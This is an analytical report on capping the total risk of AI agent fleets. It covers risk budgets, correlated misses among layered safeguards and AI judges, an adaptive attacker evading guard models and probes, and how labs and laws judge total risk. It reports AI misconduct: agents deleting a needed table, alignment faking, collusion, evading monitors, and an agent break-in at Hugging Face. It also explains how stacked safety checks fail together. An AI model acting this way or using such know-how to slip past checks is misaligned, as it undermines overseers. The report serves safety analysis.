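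Chen also proves that if each charge has at most a probability *α* of being too low, the chance that any of *n* charges is too low is at most *nα*. This holds even when the losses are related, as long as the limit *α* applies to each charge given everything that has happened so far. But the charges must be set very conservatively. To keep the overall chance below 5% for 1,000 actions, each charge must be sufficient 99.995% of the time.

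In a test on a real database, a budget of 500 units prevented the expected loss in all 30 runs because the harmful actions had charges far above 500. A budget of 6,500 units was large enough to let the agents delete a table that looked unused but was still needed. Two GPT models deleted it in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. A risk budget limits the total loss, but it does not stop a serious mistake whose charge fits within the budget.

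In *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), by contrast, a budget is the maximum risk allowed from an AI system's data, hardware or models, each of which has its own limit. CENTRY estimates the current risk from each, and these estimates can fall as well as rise. Actions don't use up the budgets. In the paper's example, a medical assistant gives an unusually confident answer without citing a source. CENTRY identifies the data as the most likely cause and makes the assistant consult two approved sources.

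The figures in that example are invented, and Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the system experimentally. They prove many guarantees, but the important ones hold only if the estimates are well calibrated and the interventions work. CENTRY also has to divide the risk among the components, and Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not determine a unique division. CENTRY therefore depends on the kind of attribution that a shared budget is supposed to make unnecessary.

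| Design | What it measures | What each limit covers | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Cautious estimates of unrecoverable loss, added up over a period | An agent, a workflow and the whole fleet | Refuses the action or asks a person |
| Du and colleagues | Running counts of activity and user-stated totals | One task | Asks the agent to reconsider, or blocks the action if the user set the limit |
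| Chen | Extra loss compared with a safe alternative, added up over a period | One boundary, such as a merchant and a customer | Takes the safe alternative or asks a person |
| Banerjee and Raju | Current level of risk, with no running total | The data, hardware and models of one AI system | Changes the component that seems responsible |

Only Mohammadi's design is built to add up losses across a whole fleet, which is what a company with many purchasing agents needs.

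### Which harms have a price

Pricing works best when the possible loss is money. The shop that can afford £100,000 of refunds a month can charge each £50 refund at £50 and be sure of staying within that limit. A budget can also limit losses from a weakness that nobody has found. In the supplier fraud, adding a name to the approved list would be charged little or nothing, so the budget wouldn't reveal the fraud. But every later payment to the fraudster would use up some of the budget, which would limit how much the fraudster could take in each period.

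Leaks, outages and damage to a company's reputation are harder to express in money. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, but does not test the idea. The company would then not have to put a dollar value on a leaked medical record, but it would still have to decide how much of the budget each disclosure uses. Counting records could be misleading, since two files that are harmless separately may identify a patient when combined.

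Chen's budget does not account for privacy, so reading data uses none of it, although the system records reads separately for review. In the payroll leak described earlier, the accounting agent could read the salaries without using any of the budget, and the system would need to detect the danger when another agent emailed them to a customer.

Commitments to outsiders are another difficult case. Chen writes that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget", yet the system charges such commitments against the budget. When Chen replayed published runs of GPT-4o on τ-bench's simulated airline tasks, flight bookings began to go through as the budget rose from 500 to 750 units. If no budget can cover a commitment, the company should require approval for it however much budget remains. Banerjee and Raju similarly write that an organisation has to check whether the law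 permits a use before setting a risk budget for it.

Some harms, such as an agent copying itself to machines outside the company's control, have neither a track record nor a clear upper limit, so the amount to deduct from the risk budget would be a guess. A low guess would allow the action while the budget still appeared to have room, and one high enough to be safe would amount to a ban. It is simpler to block the connection such actions need.

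## How much protection do several layers add up to?

Every control leaves gaps. A network gate lets through harm that travels by approved routes, and a risk budget lets through a serious mistake if the risk assigned to it fits within the budget. A company can combine controls in the hope that one will stop what another misses, and people usually estimate the benefit by multiplying the controls' failure rates. If two checks each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, together they should miss only a hundredth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing, where the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion.

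Multiplication gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss the same action. If two checks miss exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing. For the cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use an exact formula. If two layers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of dangerous actions, the fraction that both miss is

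p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the answer is 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% that multiplication predicts. The second layer is still useful, but much less so than the company may think.

### Failures with a shared cause

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) states that a common-cause failure requires a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. If a flood disables a pump and its backup in the same basement, the water is the shared cause and the pumps' shared location is the coupling mechanism.

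The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes. Suppose each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and beta is 10%. Then there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause disables both pumps, and each pump has a further 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is about

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.108%

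which is eleven times the 0.01% that multiplication predicts. A third identical pump in the same basement would only reduce it to 0.1001%. The owner would do much better to move one of the two pumps upstairs.

This simple version assumes that a shared cause disables every component. Nuclear power plants mostly use more detailed models, in which a shared cause can disable only some components, such as two pumps out of four. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments of these plants treat common-cause failures as important contributors to total risk.

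Two layers can also fail together because some cases are hard for both. Suppose each of two checks misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 50% of well-disguised ones, and one attack in ten is well disguised. Each check then misses 6.8% of all attacks. Both miss the same 2.5%, rather than the 0.46% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, and nearly all of the attacks that both miss are well disguised.

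Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this as a general rule, based on a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. If a and b are the two layers' chances of missing a particular case, then

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all cases. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 2.1%, far larger than the 0.46% from multiplication. It can also be negative. If one check struggles only with disguised attacks and the other only with plain ones, together they will miss fewer than multiplication predicts.

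### Programs and judges that make the same mistakes

The classic test of independence dates from 1986, when some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on the answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

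Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 of the cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the programmers made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and some were shared across the two universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They also cautioned that they had tested only one problem.

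Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

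Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and used each group's majority answer. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of the failures. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

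Panels of AI judges have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / ( 1 + (k − 1)φ )

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 in the three sets of questions that Kohli used, so people's errors overlapped less than the models' did.

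### One rule layer and four AI judges

A stack of safety layers normally stops an action if any layer flags it, so a dangerous action gets through only when every layer misses it. In a vote, by contrast, the majority can overrule the one judge that detects a danger. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often dangerous actions get past every layer, using 1,119 test actions of the kind an AI agent might take, such as running a command or changing a file. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions the system should block.

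One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which checked the text of the action for a pattern. The other four were language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) that read the action and gave a verdict.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, which is close to the 1.3%, or seven actions, that both missed. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. If its misses were independent of the Opus judge's, both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

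To compare different combinations, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same protection:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the fraction of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 actions, so g is 59/560, or 0.105. Of the 560 actions, 29 got past both judges, so P is 29/560, or 0.052. Dividing ln P by ln g gives −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent layer would have added. The same calculation for the rule layer and Opus gives 2.06.

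Two equally accurate layers score 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. Layers of unequal accuracy have a higher minimum possible score, because they can't jointly miss more actions than the better one misses alone. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each score, and it is between 1.00 and 1.36 for the pairs in the table.

The layers can also send an action to a person for review. This protects the company only if somebody is available to respond, so the table shows the results with and without an available reviewer.

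| Layers | Missed by all, with a reviewer | Equivalent layers | Missed by all, without a reviewer | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
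| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Without a reviewer, the rule layer paired with any one judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. With a reviewer who always decides correctly, the four judges did about as well as these pairs. Most of the difference between the results with and without a reviewer comes from GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review.

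Using a judge from another company made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and paired it with each of the other four. Without a reviewer, these pairs were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

The near-perfect result for the rule layer may not carry over to other settings. Yang's own project produced both the rules and all three collections of test actions. It tuned the rules on one collection and added more when a second exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of these two collections. They missed 53% in the third, which covered cloud systems they were not designed for. Even if a layer that misses half of all dangerous actions is fully independent of its partner, it still lets through about half of what the partner misses.

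The rule layer was also less independent on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every layer missed most of these, and for pairs that included the rules, the misses were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The evidence for independence is limited on Yang's own collections too. The rules and Opus had seven joint misses, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, and the data did not pass the formal test for independence that Yang had chosen in advance.

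### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

The benefit of an extra layer depends on how well it catches the dangerous actions that the existing layers miss. The layer that misses the fewest dangerous actions overall may therefore not be the best one for a company to add. If a shop already has a good lock on its front door, a night guard who checks only that door adds little protection, even if the guard never makes a mistake.

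Yang measured this by taking every possible trio of judges and counting the dangerous actions that the trio missed but an extra layer, either the rule layer or the remaining judge, caught. Without a reviewer, the rule layer caught between 17 and 28 such actions for each trio, while the remaining judge caught between 0 and 13. The rule layer caught more even though its overall miss rate, 13.9%, was slightly worse than the judges' average of 13.3%. With a reviewer, its advantage was smaller. Across all the trios, the rule layer caught 31 such actions and the remaining judges caught 21. The trio without GPT-5.5 accounted for 22 of the rule layer's 31 and all 21 of the judges'.

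Improving a layer can also leave the stack's overall protection unchanged. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every trio of judges had already caught the additional actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, caught nine that the trios had missed, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. The main rule layer caught far more of the trios' misses, so a layer's accuracy does matter, but it is not enough to predict what the layer will add.

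### When an attacker adapts

Yang's layers were tested on a fixed set of actions, with nobody trying to beat them. An attacker who knew the 174 rules could write an action that matches none of them. One trick may also work against several layers at once, so layers that seem independent in ordinary use can fail together under attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards with an automated attacker that tailored its requests to the safeguard it faced. The safeguards included a separate guard model, filters for odd text, and probes of the main model's internal activity. Without any safeguard, the attacker got harmful answers to 74% of its requests. The guard model reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard, which compared the main model's answers across several altered copies of a request, reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

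That layer was also less secure than it seemed. A second attacker, which rewrote its requests differently, got past the guard model 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the effort. In ordinary tests, one of the probes had been good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the attacker's requests because the attacker had learned to rewrite them so that the probe classified them as harmless.

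Alotaibi and Ahmed also looked at whether different safeguards let through the same harmful requests. They found about as much overlap between two safeguards as between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The safeguards may share weaknesses, or some requests may just be easier to get answered than others, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Yang faced the same difficulty, and estimated that hard cases explain between 32% and 62% of the excess misses that judges share.

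The main model in these attacks was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The researchers chose it because they could study joint failures only if the safeguards failed fairly often. On a model with stronger safety training, the attacks succeeded too rarely for a precise comparison.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

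Several AI companies describe their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques (methods of training or designing AI systems to behave as people intend) differ enough for this approach to work. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail.

Three of the techniques resemble current practice. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

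- The model's abilities improve very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The other two conditions are that AI systems collude with one another and that developers are unwilling to bear the cost of a safer method.

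Even a small shared weakness would make the one-in-ten-billion estimate far too low. Suppose each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from one condition that defeats them all. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than the estimate. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but making the shared condition less likely would help a great deal.

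The remaining techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose deception but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes the patterns of internal activity that accompany traits such as dishonesty. It does not depend on a human judge, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might evade it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, since the only condition that makes both fail is poor behaviour in new situations.

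Taken literally, their table supports another combination even more strongly, Scientist AI with representation engineering, because it lists no condition that clearly defeats both. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its main weakness is that it may sacrifice too much performance. If developers do not build it for that reason, representation engineering would have to work alone.

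The table also doesn't distinguish between a technique that prevents a problem and one that the problem doesn't affect. It marks human ratings as safe from collusion because people provide them, but human ratings don't stop AI systems from colluding after training. So two techniques may share no weakness in the table and still leave the same danger unaddressed.

Some of the table's entries are also uncertain. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the results. Dung and Mai mark this technique in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and don't estimate how likely any of the conditions are.

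The experiments with programs and judges make it plausible that similar techniques have similar weaknesses, but nobody has measured how often these seven fail together. The analysis is therefore a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates that come from multiplying, and to look for techniques with different weaknesses, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls that work after training, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they are so different from the seven. A network gate, for instance, can block a connection whether or not the model has learned the right goals.

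### Choosing a few controls that differ

Suppose a company has four similar AI judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and half of each judge's misses come from a weakness they all share. Together they miss about 5%. If the company replaced three of the judges with one different kind of layer that also misses 10%, but whose misses are independent of the remaining judge's, the two layers together would miss 1%.

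Buying models from different companies is usually not enough to make layers different. Ghanem points out that such models may have learned from much of the same public text, and a company may run them with the same instructions and tools. Fixed rules and mathematical proofs work differently from language models, so among the faults they cover, they are less likely to miss the same ones a model misses. But every layer can still miss a mistake in the company's requirements. In the supplier fraud, the two rules worked as the company intended, and a second check that the agents had followed them would have found nothing wrong.

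System-wide controls can check very different things. A gate checks an action's destination, a spending limit checks its possible cost, and a monitor is meant to interpret its meaning. The spending limit is particularly useful alongside the other two because it can cap losses without identifying which payments are dangerous.

These controls may still share a single checkpoint. Suppose three independent controls each miss 10% of dangerous actions, so all three miss 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that an agent gets around the checkpoint, the total chance of failure is about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the bypass. A fourth control at the same checkpoint would barely reduce it. The company should close the bypass or place a control somewhere else, such as a limit that its bank enforces.

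Controls can also depend on the same information. If both the budget and the monitor accept an agent's own description of a payment, one false description defeats both. The company may have to check for such dependencies more than once, because layers that start out independent can gradually become less so as the company updates them.

Every extra layer also stops some harmless work. If five independent layers each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate payments, together they stop nearly 10%, or about 19,000 a day in a fleet that makes 200,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% the researchers had estimated from testing each safeguard separately. Many of the test requests resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

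Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the whole stack. The test needs a large number of dangerous actions, because the layers of a good stack rarely all miss the same one. In one of Yang's collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rule layer and any of the judges, but the true rate of joint misses could still be above 2%.

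## How much total risk is acceptable, and who sets the limit?

A company that has tested its layers of protection still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. It can start from an acceptable total and give each possible cause a share, which is called risk apportionment. Or it can put its controls in place first, then estimate the remaining risk and judge it as a whole, which is called overall residual-risk evaluation. Civil aviation is the classic example of apportionment, while makers of medical devices have to evaluate the overall residual risk.

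### Dividing a total among causes

Aviation's figures come from its accident record. According to European guidance on certifying large aircraft, serious accidents historically happened about once in every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed these systems one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all pitch control, and gave each an equal share:

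(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The designer therefore has to show that each of these conditions should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The 100 shares add up to a limit for the whole aircraft of once in ten million flight hours. This limit holds even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one happening can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

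The total is not valid if a failure condition is missing from the list or in the wrong class. Boeing classed unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. A major condition is allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

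Aviation's limit is also a rate, so the number of accidents can grow with traffic. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, aircraft that meet every target could still have five serious accidents a year from system faults, or ten if traffic doubles. An AI developer has the same problem if it approves a model before release and use of the model later grows tenfold.

### Judging what is left

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also begins with separate risks. The manufacturer identifies hazards, reduces the risk from each and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must then weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the device's intended use. If the total is too high, the manufacturer can add controls, redesign the device or narrow its intended use.

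The standard sets no numerical limit on risk, because a risk that is acceptable in a pump that keeps a dying patient alive would be unacceptable in a thermometer. But it requires the manufacturer to choose its method and criteria in advance, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria after a disappointing result.

A company can judge whether its total risk is acceptable without tracing that risk to specific tasks. The payment fleet described earlier can be expected to cause about seven serious losses a year, worth about £7 million in all. The company can compare that figure with the value of the fleet's work, even though it doesn't know which payments will fail. To divide the risk among the agents, it would have to set a share for each one and check that the agent kept to it. With 500 agents, each would cause a serious loss about once in 70 years, so the company could never tell from its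 records whether a particular agent had exceeded its share. In the supplier fraud, it couldn't even assign sensible shares, because the whole risk comes from the connection between two rules.

The company still needs to estimate the total risk. It can use its accounts if losses are fairly common, but it has no record of losses from a catastrophe that has never happened. It then has to list the ways the catastrophe could happen and estimate the risk of each, and the total will cover only the ways it thought of. Judging the total risk therefore avoids the need for attribution most easily when harms are frequent enough to count. It also doesn't show where to cut the risk if the total is too high.

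### What European law limits

The EU's AI Act sorts most AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict rules for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots have to disclose that they are machines, and the Act places few or no requirements on most other uses. These targeted controls are better suited to the risk that a hiring tool may treat applicants unfairly than to a risk that could come from any use of a model.

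For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act resembles the medical standard. The provider has to judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. This limits total risk only for one system at a time. A company with twenty such systems makes twenty judgements, and none of them has to cover harm that arises between the systems.

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whatever people use them for. This means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify how much systemic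 risk is acceptable.

A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet these duties, goes further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the first part of the Code's Measure 4.1. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then determine whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they all are.

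This is the closest that the public rules for frontier models discussed here come to a limit on total risk. But signatories choose their own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaching the Code.

### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

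The law sets no limit on how much of this risk a developer may create. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing it. A developer that follows a weak framework may therefore be in a better legal position than one that falls short of a strict framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both California's law and the European Code, adopts the single-incident test. It defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. The word "including" leaves OpenAI free to count other severe harms, but the single-incident test is the only part of the definition with numbers.

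A harm can far exceed these numbers and still fail the test. Suppose hospitals use a model to help with prescriptions, and its advice contributes to one extra death a year in each of 5,000 hospitals. That is 5,000 deaths a year, but no incident involves more than one. Or suppose 20,000 companies each lose $100,000 because their purchasing agents share a flaw, for a total of $2 billion. A lawyer could argue that the losses were a single incident if they all happened in one morning, but this would be much harder to argue if they were spread over a year.

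Apart from the single-incident test, OpenAI divides systemic risk into cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation, where it considers its approach exploratory. Before deployment, it reviews the tiers in each category, adds a safety margin and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework gives no method for combining the categories and covers one model at a time, so OpenAI couldn't use it to tell whether several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one.

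Manipulation is the most diffuse of the four risks. OpenAI believes that tests before release may be less suitable for it than "system level mitigations" such as monitoring after deployment. So where the company can't tie a risk to a measurable capability, it prefers a control that covers all use. But it hasn't said how much manipulation would be too much.

OpenAI (2026) says its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. However, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it can identify a causal pathway to the harm and measure the capability behind it, and if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A loss that builds up slowly and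 could still be remedied fails the last condition, however large it becomes. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions.

These limits can still have consequences within a category. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold, and that it paused some of its work. OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader test, though it still covers only a single model. At each stage from training to public release, staff evaluate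 whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

### Company judgements of the total

Google DeepMind sets its limits by capability. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. It has separate levels for misuse, AI research and models that pursue the wrong goals. The lowest level for weapons of mass destruction is worded much like a limit on total risk, because it refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale. But it covers only harm from weapons, and the framework sets no limit on the combined risk from all its levels.

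Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does require an overall judgement. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It assesses the risk that remains from each threat after its controls, then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The medical standard follows the same order, but it requires a device manufacturer to set its criteria for an acceptable total in advance. Anthropic's policy contains no such criterion, numerical or otherwise.

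When it introduced these reports, Anthropic (2026) described them as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. The first report, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long, but its overall assessment takes up only two sentences. Anthropic judged the risk from each priority threat to be low, with a caveat about speeding up AI development in general, and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But several low risks don't necessarily make a low total. If four threats each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 4%.

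The total also covers only the threats on the company's list. Anthropic prioritizes a few threats because it expects to build better safeguards that way than by spreading its effort thinly. This is reasonable for preventing catastrophes, but it leaves many small harms from ordinary use out of the total.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, has a more explicit structure for one threat, misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company treats this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. The total has three parts: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. In symbols,

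R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

where, for each part, p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards don't prevent. No term refers to a task or an agent, so the formula gives a total without that kind of attribution. Mowshowitz objects that it is true by definition and doesn't help unless somebody can measure the terms. I think it has some value even without good measurements, because it forces the company to state which of the three factors makes a risk low. But a total built from nine guesses is still a guess.

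Anthropic raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a new measurement of harm. An overall judgement can also go wrong without anybody noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The February assessment fell within that period.

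The texts compare as follows on the question of whether they limit total risk.

| Text | What it judges | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Each hazard, then the whole system | Yes, for one system at a time |
| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk, then all of them | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| SB 53 | Whether the developer follows its published framework | No |
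| OpenAI, both frameworks | Each category of risk, for one model at a time | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Each critical capability level | No |
| Anthropic | Each priority threat, then all of them | An overall judgement with no set limit |

None of these texts caps total exposure over a period, as a risk budget does for a fleet of purchasing agents.

### Why lawmakers count single incidents

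A narrow definition has good reasons behind it. A single incident has a date, a place and identifiable victims, so a court can establish what happened and whether the model contributed. A developer can also tell in advance which outcomes the law covers. If a law prohibited "too much total harm", a developer could comply in January and be in breach by June because its customers had doubled their use. Harm spread over thousands of cases would also raise the problem of the three ordering agents, since each defendant could argue that the harm would have happened without its involvement.

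Sudden disasters may deserve special treatment too, because they can overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to correct a mistake. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Other laws, such as those on negligence and faulty products, already deal with many smaller harms.

But regulators can sometimes prove a diffuse harm without tracing any individual case. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it as among those who took a placebo. The comparison showed that the drug caused harm, even though nobody could say which patients would have stayed well without it. A similar comparison could work for the prescribing model in 5,000 hospitals, if some of them didn't use it. The difficulty of proving diffuse harm is therefore a better reason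 for courts to use single-incident rules than for companies to leave accumulated harm out of their own limits.

The word "foreseeable", in both SB 53 and OpenAI's definition, may matter as much as the numbers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Negligence law usually requires a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events, so it may not matter that OpenAI could hardly have predicted which agents would take part or what route they would use. On that point, the *Preparedness Framework* had warned in April 2025 that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage all its other risks.

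That warning doesn't settle the case, which is still at an early stage. If the court decides a general warning is enough, a developer that knows its fleet might cause serious harm won't be excused because it couldn't tell which agent would do it. If the court requires a more specific prediction, diffuse risks will mostly fall outside the definition, because nobody can make such predictions about them. But the broader reading could turn candid risk reports into evidence against the companies that write them, which would give companies a reason to write less.

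### Who decides for everyone

AI developers largely choose their own risk targets, unlike aircraft makers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that Anthropic's reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. It must also obtain one whenever the Trust asks, although that review may stay private.

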